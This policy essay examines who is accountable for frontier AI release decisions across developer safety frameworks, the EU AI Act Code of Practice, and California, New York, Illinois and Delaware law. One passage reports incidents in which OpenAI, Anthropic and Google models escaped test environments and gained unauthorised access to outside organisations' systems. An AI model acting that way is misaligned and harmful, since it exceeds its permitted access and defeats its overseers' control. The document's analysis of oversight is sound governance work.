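Suppose a released model helps someone carry out a chemical attack, and a legislator wants to question whoever accepted the risk. At Meta she could call Wang, whichever passage of the framework is right, because he oversees the whole process. At Microsoft she would first have to find out which executives were responsible for AI governance at the time and whether one of them had delegated the decision. At Amazon she would need to know who counted as senior leadership. At Google she would have to identify the governance function and its members. At xAI she could not tell from the framework whether any one person had made the decision.

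A title is better than nothing, since staff know where to take a problem and the role continues when its holder leaves. But most tests of real authority concern the person. To judge whether the holder is independent, outsiders need to know who they are, what else they run, how long they have been there and what they stand to gain from a launch. Titles also change hands, as OpenAI's Head of Preparedness did, so anyone investigating an old decision needs the date as well as the title to identify who held the role.

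Natasha Crampton signs Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) as Chief Responsible AI Officer. Under the framework, that officer reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them. Microsoft does not say whether Crampton is also one of the executives or delegates who approve risky models, though a reader could easily assume so from her signature on the report. The public therefore does not know who applies the framework to a particular model.

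Companies have a fair reason to be careful about publishing names, since doing so can expose staff to harassment and make one person the scapegoat for a decision that many people shaped. That is a good argument for protecting the evaluators, but a much weaker one for protecting senior executives, who are usually public figures already and whose pay reflects their responsibility.

Fixing this would take little extra work. Meta already promises to publish a report with each major release, explaining its reasons and describing the internal process that led to the recommendation. Meta could also name who approved the release, give the date, and say whether the Director of Alignment and Risk agreed. The other developers could do the same in the documents they publish with their models.

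### Developers without a framework

Mistral promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, includes Mistral among the signatories that had not yet published one. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging the company to publish a full framework and its governance structure.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, the legal page for a model released on December 2, 2025, names no responsible person. It classifies the model as a "General Purpose AI Model" without giving a reason. The label may matter because the EU's duties on systemic risk cover only the most capable models of this kind. If Mistral believes that none of its models is in that group, it may see no need for an officer to approve high-risk releases. But Mistral did promise a framework, and a framework is partly meant to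 explain how a company would know when its models had become dangerous.

The Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no published framework either, according to the Future of Life Institute. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, made the same promise as Mistral, and METR lists two more Chinese signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax, that had not kept it. Alibaba does divide safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team, but outsiders can't see which team would prevail if the two disagreed about a launch. Z.ai has some procedures for responding to incidents.

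The Future of Life Institute attributes the three companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety, and its reviewers called leaving the matter entirely to the government "complete passivity". That is a little harsh on their accountability, because a company can answer to a regulator without telling the public how. Where the law requires a company to designate a responsible person, that duty is in some ways stronger than a voluntary role such as Anthropic's, because the company can't remove it by revising a policy and the state can punish a breach.

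Such a duty might still do little to prevent a catastrophe. The designated person would answer to officials, who may care more about forbidden content or data leaks than about biological weapons, and the public might never learn who that person is. Responsibility for a model's safety also does not automatically include the power to delay its release, so the person could face a penalty for a launch they could not stop.

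## What does the EU Code of Practice require?

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to divide responsibility for severe risks into four functions, assign each to a suitable level of the company, and give the people who carry them out enough resources. They don't promise to publish anyone's name or to let any one person stop a release.

### How the AI Act and the Code fit together

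The AI Act is binding law. It puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. These companies must assess and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for the makers of the most advanced models. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, which should save it paperwork, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

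### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies that probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the same promises about responsibility that the full signatories made. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were not on the list.

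Mistral signed the code but has published no safety framework, and outsiders can't tell whether it has a private one, is late with one, or doesn't need one. If one of its models poses systemic risk, Mistral must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, an unredacted framework that describes how the company allocates responsibility. The public might not see that framework. If none of its models poses such a risk, the chapter doesn't yet require anything of Mistral.

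### The four functions

Commitment 8 of the chapter deals with responsibility. Its first part, Measure 8.1, requires signatories to define clear responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation", including these four:

1. **Oversight:** supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk.
2. **Ownership:** managing the risks themselves, and the response to serious incidents.
3. **Support and monitoring:** helping with the company's risk management and checking how it is going.
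4. **Assurance:** telling the board, or a similar independent body, whether the company's risk management is adequate.

Signatories can divide these functions among the board or another independent body, executives, operational teams and, where they exist, internal and external auditors in whatever way suits their structure. A company can also adopt an arrangement described in Measure 8.1. If that arrangement is appropriate for the risks its models pose, the company is presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

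| Function | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, with managers under them responsible for particular areas |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
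| Assurance | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent and, where appropriate, outside help |

At smaller companies, one director can take on the oversight, and the board can provide the assurance itself by periodically reviewing the company's risk management. These companies also need an executive to support and monitor risk management, but the Code does not repeat for them the condition that this person must stay out of research and product development.

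Suppose, as before, that evaluators don't have time to finish a biology test and mention this only in an appendix. Under the model arrangement, the head of research owns the risk and has to get the test finished. The chief risk officer is responsible for the risk assessment and should notice that part of it is missing. The head of internal audit later examines whether the risk officer usually learns of gaps like this one, and reports to the board committee. Without that report, the committee would depend on what the head of research chose to tell it.

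Adding checkers can make each one less careful, as Sagan argued about guards at nuclear sites. The Code reduces that danger somewhat because its four functions involve different work. The auditor is not supposed to repeat the risk officer's assessment, so the risk officer has less reason to count on the auditor to catch mistakes in it. A company could still lose this benefit by giving three people the same summary to approve.

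### The executive who may not run research

Samwald and colleagues bar the executive who supports and monitors risk management from also running the activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. The model arrangement gives ownership of the risk to executives who do run those activities.

This is a sensible combination. The head of research can change how staff train a model, and might leave safety to another executive if that executive were responsible for the risk. But the head of research also has an interest in launching the model, so someone without that interest should assess the danger. Dividing the work between two people provides some of both the knowledge and the independence that Thompson wanted in overseers.

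However, the condition belongs to the optional arrangement, so a company that breaks it has not necessarily broken the Code. The company loses the presumption and has to show that its allocation is clear and suitable. The AI Office might accept the company's case, particularly if the company had another strong source of independent criticism.

The condition also restricts only what else the executive runs. A risk officer could hold a large amount of company stock and still meet it. The officer could also report to the head of research, who could then set the officer's pay. Meta has not signed the Code, but its structure illustrates how little separation the condition might guarantee. Its Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer. If the director counted as an executive and ran no research or products, Meta could probably meet the condition without changing anything.

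### Resources and risk culture

Under Measure 8.2, a signatory's management bodies must oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. The resources include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. This goes further than the Seoul commitments, which mentioned only "sufficient resources". A risk officer without computing power could not run serious tests, even with a large staff. An officer who saw only management's summaries of other teams' results might test for the wrong things.

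The measure could help OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose part-time members have no publicly known staff of their own. If OpenAI relies on the SSC for oversight under the Code, the committee is entitled to appropriate resources, just as the executives are. OpenAI could argue that regular briefings are enough for a committee of directors. The AI Office would then have to decide what counts as "appropriate", which the chapter's glossary defines only as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

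Measure 8.3 asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk. Possible signs of this culture include leaders who explain the framework to staff, clear channels for challenging decisions, and pay and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking. Other signs are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and that people who take evidence to the authorities don't face retaliation. These are examples, so signatories don't have to run a survey.

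Even if staff honestly say in a survey that they are comfortable raising concerns, they may still leave a widely known problem to someone else, as research by Hussain, Tangirala and colleagues suggests. Measure 8.1 is probably the better remedy for this, because it makes someone responsible for dealing with the problem.

Neither measure contains a number, such as a minimum budget or a target score. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) left out key performance indicators and said not to expect any in the final version. That draft had 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk, while the final chapter has ten. Leaving out numbers was reasonable, since a rule that 5% of staff must work on safety, for example, would mostly encourage companies to relabel existing staff as safety staff. But without numbers, a developer and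 the AI Office can disagree about how to interpret most of Commitment 8.

### Where Anthropic's and OpenAI's roles fit

The table below sorts the two companies' published roles into the four functions. The placements are an interpretation of the model arrangement, and the AI Office has published no such assessment of either company. Both companies also have separate documents for their legal duties, and may have told the AI Office about other roles.

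| Function | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | **Fits:** the board's safety and risk committee, perhaps with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | **Fits:** the SSC |
| Ownership | **Fits:** the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | **Fits** if the chief executive decides; **doubtful** if he designates someone else |
| Support and monitoring | **Doubtful:** the RSO has many of the duties but also runs research | **Doubtful:** the head of safety, with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) |
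| Assurance | **Doubtful:** outside reviewers examine some Risk Reports | **Missing** from the decision-making rules in the Preparedness Framework |

Oversight is the easiest function to match to an existing body. Anthropic has a board committee for safety and risk, which fits the model arrangement. OpenAI's SSC belongs to the nonprofit, not the company that builds the models, but the arrangement also allows another suitable independent body. Both would qualify, although only the SSC is known to have the power to halt a release, because Measure 8.1 covers who is responsible for oversight, not what powers they have to act on a problem.

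Anthropic's RSO is harder to classify. Several of the officer's duties, such as overseeing how the company implements its policy and receiving reports of breaches, seem to be support and monitoring. But Jared Kaplan, who presumably still holds the post, is also chief science officer, so he could not fill that function in the model arrangement. He fits the ownership role well, since he approves model decisions and helps run the research that creates the risk.

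On this reading, Anthropic has two owners and no obvious monitor. It could solve the problem by giving the monitoring duties to a second executive who runs no research or products. Kaplan could stay on as RSO, and Anthropic would still benefit from his technical knowledge. Alternatively, Anthropic could argue that internal critics, outside reviewers and the LTBT together do the monitor's work. That might satisfy Measure 8.1 itself, but not the condition for the presumption, which requires an executive.

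At OpenAI, the chief executive fits the ownership role because he makes the final decision on a release and is responsible for research and products. If he designates someone else, a head of research would qualify, but a lawyer or a junior manager probably would not.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety, is the most likely candidate for support and monitoring, since the research leaders for each kind of risk report to her. She would meet the condition if she runs no products and no research that makes models more capable. She would also have to belong to the Code's "management body in its executive function". The glossary ties that term to a company's formal governing body under national law, but the examples include a vice president, so the drafters presumably meant senior executives more generally. The SAG does much of the monitoring in practice, but it wouldn't qualify because it is a group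 of staff rather than an executive.

OpenAI's internal roles may also be too narrow for the Code. Samwald and colleagues list four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not include manipulation as a category, so someone outside that process must presumably be responsible for it.

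Assurance is the weakest function at both companies. Anthropic's outside reviewers are meant to be independent, and their comments reach people other than management. But a review is compulsory only in some cases, and it mostly covers whether the company's conclusions about its models are sound, not whether its whole risk management system works. OpenAI's decision-making rules give no duties to an auditor. Both companies may well have internal auditors, as most large companies do, and if so, adding model safety to their audits would be an easy improvement.

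### What the Code leaves open

Commitment 8 requires a signatory to allocate responsibility, but not to tell the public who has it. The framework it sends to the AI Office must describe the allocation, and job titles would presumably be enough. Signatories publish only a summary of the framework, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove sensitive commercial information.

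The public can learn little about how a signatory such as Google has allocated responsibilities. Google DeepMind says it has allocated them at every level, in wording close to that of Measure 8.1, but does not say to whom. The AI Office may have received more detail.

Measure 4.2 of the Code allows a signatory to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the signatory must first reduce them, and withhold or withdraw the model if necessary. This is stricter in one respect than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which lets management weigh the benefits of going ahead against the risks. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code does not specify who applies them or who has the power to stop development or release.

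Under the Code, if a signatory's head of research considers a new model's cyber risk acceptable and its chief risk officer does not, the company can follow the head of research and release the model. No rule sends the dispute to the board. A good risk culture should allow the risk officer to challenge the decision, but the challenge does not block the release.

The AI Office has some ways to find out about such an override. By launch, the company must give it a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and how the company decided to proceed. If the AI Office agrees, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but an interim version with the explanation is still due without delay. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions about systemic risk and show these to the AI Office on request. The text does not expressly require a record of who objected, though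 an official could ask for one.

People who work with AI providers can use a secure tool to report possible violations of the AI Act directly to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A risk officer bypassed by management could use it, though doing so could harm their career.

The Code does not make the responsible person personally liable either. The Commission fines the company, so an executive who approved a dangerous model might lose a bonus or a job but would not have to pay a fine. That may be for the best as long as the monitor has no power to stop a launch, because personal fines would punish people for decisions that others made. Thompson's intelligence director was in that position. Fining the executives who approve releases would be easier to justify, but the law would first have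 to require companies to identify them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the AI Office can demand documents, get access to models for testing, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier noted in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

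Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission could fine a company only for breaching the Act. If a signatory had never appointed anyone to monitor its risk management, the Commission would probably need to argue that the company had therefore failed to assess or reduce systemic risk. That would be hard to prove in the abstract, but much easier after an accident. Fines also take time, because a regulation in force since August 10 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*) lets companies see the file and respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings.

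The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under the Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, named three subjects: security, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not list how companies allocate responsibility, but a question about why a model escaped its test environment could easily lead to one about who was in charge of it.

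Such escapes led to the first serious test of the Commission's powers. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who was more cautious, saying the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. By December 6, there was no public finding against either company on these incidents, or on how any signatory allocates responsibility.

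*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, when a Gemini model accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss cases in which developers had lost control of models.

The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. The Code is clearer, because its signatories promise to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. They also promise to make someone responsible for the response to serious incidents. If a company learns that its model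 was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it must send the AI Office an initial report within five days.

A promise in a voluntary code probably can't let the Commission fine companies for conduct the Act doesn't cover. This matters for named officers because some of their most important decisions concern models that only the company's own staff use. If the Act exempts those models, an officer could let a reckless internal experiment go ahead, and the company might break its promise under the Code without facing a fine under the Act.

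Changes to the AI Act's timetable have not postponed these requirements. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Those rules are separate from the duties on general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the package became law, noted that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over such models. A staff shortage is a more likely obstacle. Lawfare cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

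## What do American laws require?

No American AI law in force in early December 2026 appears to require a frontier developer to name a safety officer. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so a safety officer has legal backing under that law only if the company's framework includes the role. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. Under a much older rule in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, directors and officers can be personally liable for ignoring serious legal trouble at their company.

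### The governance clause in SB 53

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

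The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. One is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". Another is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. Nothing in the law requires the company to designate an officer, publish a name or have an executive sign anything. A company could comply by describing a committee without identifying its members.

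SB 53 does not require developers to name a responsible officer. The common impression that it does probably comes from SB 1047, an earlier California bill that went much further. The "natural person" mentioned in SB 53's rules on release reports is a member of the public, who must have some way to contact the developer.

### How SB 53 can still bind people

A large developer must publish its framework and comply with it, so a rule the company wrote for itself can become legally binding. If a framework requires the head of safety to approve every release and the chief executive launches a model without that approval, the company has broken state law. If the framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function", as Google DeepMind's does, almost any internal approval would satisfy it. A precise promise therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, and a cautious lawyer would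 presumably advise the company against giving an officer a clear veto in writing.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, so a launch over the Responsible Scaling Officer's objection might violate the policy without violating SB 53, unless the company's separate compliance document gives the officer the same authority over launches.

The ban on false statements partly fills this gap. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement, in its framework or elsewhere, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If Anthropic announced that its officer had approved a launch when he had refused, it would probably violate SB 53 even though the approval rule was voluntary. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a company that sincerely promised its officer a veto, then changed its mind a year later,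 would have a decent defence.

Companies can also change their frameworks. SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so a company could perhaps remove an officer's veto, launch a model the next day and disclose the change weeks later. A court might hold that the published version binds the company until it publishes a new one, but the law's text does not settle this.

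Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law does not specify how to count violations, so the total could be higher if a court counted several. The company pays the penalty, not the executive who made the decision. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Legislators originally planned a maximum of $10 million but, according to a California Legislature analysis, cut it in a late round of amendments that also added the good-faith exemption. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

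Detecting violations is a bigger problem than the size of the fine. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and must depend on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not. If a chief executive bypassed a safety officer, the state would probably find out only if someone inside the company reported it.

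### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to designate senior staff to ensure that employees and contractors followed the safety protocol, and to monitor and report on their compliance. An outside auditor would have had to assess each year whether the developer had really empowered those staff. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general.

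The signed statement would have had to describe how the signer checked that the company was complying, including the materials they read and the tests behind their conclusion. It would also have had to assess the risk that the safety protocol would be insufficient even if everyone followed it. In the earlier example, where staff mention an unfinished biology test only in an appendix, a signer required to list the evidence would have had a strong reason to read the appendix, or at least to ask whether any tests were incomplete.

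However, the bill did not expressly give the designated staff power to stop a model's release, and the signer's first statement could come up to 30 days after it. An earlier draft would have required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but the final bill did not. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order against a company that broke the law, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a penalty.

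Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of their use, so the veto doesn't show that he opposed designated officers. He then set up an expert working group, whose advice shaped SB 53 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). SB 53 leaves out the earlier bill's provisions on senior staff and signatures.

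### New York's disappearing officer

New York's RAISE Act originally included a duty that California law lacks. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, it required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers that they would amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, so the duty may technically have been in force for about a week before the amendment removed it.

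Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the safety protocol, including its provision for designated staff, with a framework modelled on California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats SB 53's phrase about internal governance practices but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles them, which may make it harder to comply with a single vague sentence.

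New York requires each large developer to name three people whom the state can contact with inquiries. The office that collects the names may not publish them. A junior lawyer could fill the role. The same office can also add reporting and publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to ask who approves releases, without a new law.

### Illinois and the empowered officer

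Illinois has come closest to reviving the idea with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that, from 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to assess their internal controls, including their "designation and empowerment of senior personnel".

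This wording is almost identical to SB 1047's instruction to auditors, but SB 1047 also had a separate clause that required companies to designate such people. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state senate has no equivalent clause among its rules on frameworks. The legislature seems to have copied the audit requirement but not the duty it was meant to check. An Illinois developer could argue that it need not designate anyone, though its auditor would then have to record that, and few companies would want to publish such a finding.

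The word "empowerment" is the most valuable part because an auditor who took it seriously would have to find out whether the safety officer could see raw test results, had enough staff and had ever won an argument about a launch. These questions are close to the tests of real authority that outsiders can't apply from published frameworks. An auditor would be better placed than a journalist to answer them, because the law gives auditors access to the materials they need.

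The developer must publish the audit report but may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted version. A company might claim that the names of its decision-makers are sensitive, but it would have to describe and justify its redactions, which should at least discourage it from blacking out the whole passage.

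| Law | Status | Duties about responsible people | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Designate senior staff, have an officer sign a yearly statement, and let an auditor assess the staff's power | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat, where the violation caused harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 1, 2026 | Describe internal governance practices | $1 million per violation |
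| RAISE Act, original (New York) | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 | Designate senior staff responsible for compliance | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, amended (New York) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Describe internal governance practices in detail and give the state three contacts | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Describe internal governance practices and let an auditor assess the designation and power of senior staff | $1 million, then $3 million |

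### Proposals to strengthen or replace SB 53

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent advice on SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They call the law a critical first step and want California to build up outside evaluation of models, ensure that it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of them has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, which may make the report more likely to have some effect. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is the former trustee who now works for Anthropic.

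A named officer would help with at least two of these three priorities, though it is not one of them. SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and someone has to decide whether a strange event in a test environment qualifies. In automated research, many of the important decisions would concern models that only the company's staff use, so no public launch would prompt outsiders to ask who had approved them. California could adopt Illinois's sentence about senior staff and add the missing duty to designate them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) measured SB 53 against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment. This change would address part of that gap.

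The case for leaving the law alone is that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for this reason that mandatory transparency is the right place to start. The argument is good against writing a particular biology test into law, because the test might be obsolete in a year, but much weaker against requiring developers to designate a safety officer, which would make as much sense for the models of 2030 as for today's.

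*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If the override covered SB 53, developers would no longer be legally required to follow their own frameworks, and their safety officers would lose any protection SB 53 gives them. A federal power to block a release would be a far stronger check than a $1 million fine, but it would come from outside the company.

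Other federal proposals also rely mainly on people outside the companies. The bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would have the government license organisations to audit large developers, according to DLA Piper. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. None of these drafts is reported to include a designated officer or a personal certification.

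### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Delaware's rules on board oversight come from court decisions rather than an AI law. In *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company accused of paying doctors illegally for referrals, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for finding out whether the company is obeying the law. The Delaware Supreme Court later said that directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. A shareholder who sues must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

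*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. The ice-cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings about hygiene, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for learning about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor risks that are "mission critical" to the business. Food safety was clearly mission critical for Blue Bell because it made only ice cream, and the same reasoning arguably applies to model safety at a company that makes only AI.

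In the *McDonald's* case (2023), shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. An officer's duty is generally limited to their own area, and they must report serious warnings to the people above them.

This ruling gives a safety officer's job description legal weight. Anthropic's officer has to receive reports of possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. If those reports also showed that the company was breaking its SB 53 framework, and the officer deliberately kept them from the board, shareholders could argue that he had breached his duty of oversight. If a company has not assigned the job to anyone, each executive could plausibly reply that the warnings were someone else's responsibility.

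SB 53 may also have made such claims easier to bring. Delaware judges have been much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for taking a business risk that turned out badly. Since the start of 2026, a large developer that ignores its own safety framework has been breaking California law, whereas before it was usually only breaking a promise. A board that learns of this and does nothing is now in a worse legal position.

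Even so, shareholders rarely win. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Because shareholders sue on the company's behalf, they must usually first show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. The *McDonald's* case ended because the shareholders could not show this. Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings. He then dismissed the claim against the human resources chief because a board that was not itself at fault could decide whether to pursue him.

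Anthropic and OpenAI would have a better defence than Blue Bell because both have committees that monitor safety. A shareholder would probably have to prove that directors had consciously ignored what those committees learned. Any damages would go to the company, not to people its model had hurt, and if a reckless launch made money, the company might have no loss to recover. Insurers often pay, as they did when Boeing's directors settled a claim over two fatal crashes for $237.5 million in 2021. The duty is therefore most useful before harm occurs, as a reason for directors to ask for safety reports and keep proper minutes.

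### Should safety officers be personally liable?

The state laws on frontier AI fine companies, and SB 1047 would also have placed the duties and most of the penalties on the developer. The argument for penalizing executives personally is that a company can treat a $1 million fine as a cost of doing business, but few executives would feel that way about losing their own money or being barred from the industry.

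Personal liability could give a safety officer more influence. An officer who doubts a safety test can tell an impatient chief executive, "I can't legally sign this," which is harder to dismiss than a difference of opinion. A legal duty would also restore some of the support that Anthropic's officer lost in version 3 of the policy, and the company could not revise that duty.

One objection is that officers who fear liability protect themselves rather than the public. They might demand more paperwork, or delay harmless models because nobody is taken to court for not releasing a model. Worse, they might avoid commissioning a test whose result they would have to act on. This is especially likely in frontier AI because experts disagree about what counts as an adequate test, and a jury would judge the decision after a disaster.

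The other main objection is that liability could drive away qualified candidates. People with the technical knowledge to assess a model for sabotage can earn a great deal in research without the risk of being sued. Companies might then fill the post with lawyers who are good at documenting decisions but poor at spotting a flawed experiment. Higher pay and insurance would attract better candidates, but generous insurance would also remove much of the deterrent effect of liability.

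These objections are a strong case against liability for being wrong, but a fairly weak one against liability for lying. An honest expert has little to fear from a rule that punishes only people who knowingly certify a test that never happened, conceal a serious warning from the board, or launch a model without a required approval. The rule should cover the chief executive as well as the safety officer, because the chief executive is usually the one who can bypass the process. California could start with SB 1047's signed statement, require it before a release instead of up to 30 days after, and fine anyone who signs it knowing it is false.

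## Have these roles stopped or changed a decision?

Safety committees and officers have probably changed some decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic, but outsiders can rarely tell which ones. The best evidence is sworn testimony from Zico Kolter, chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), that the committee twice formally asked for a delay. In 2026 both companies delayed, restricted or paused powerful models for safety reasons, usually without saying who had decided. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is not publicly known to have refused a launch that the chief executive wanted.

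### Why a veto is hard to see

An officer has changed a decision if someone with power wanted to go ahead, the officer objected, and the plan changed because of the objection. Companies usually publish only the new plan.

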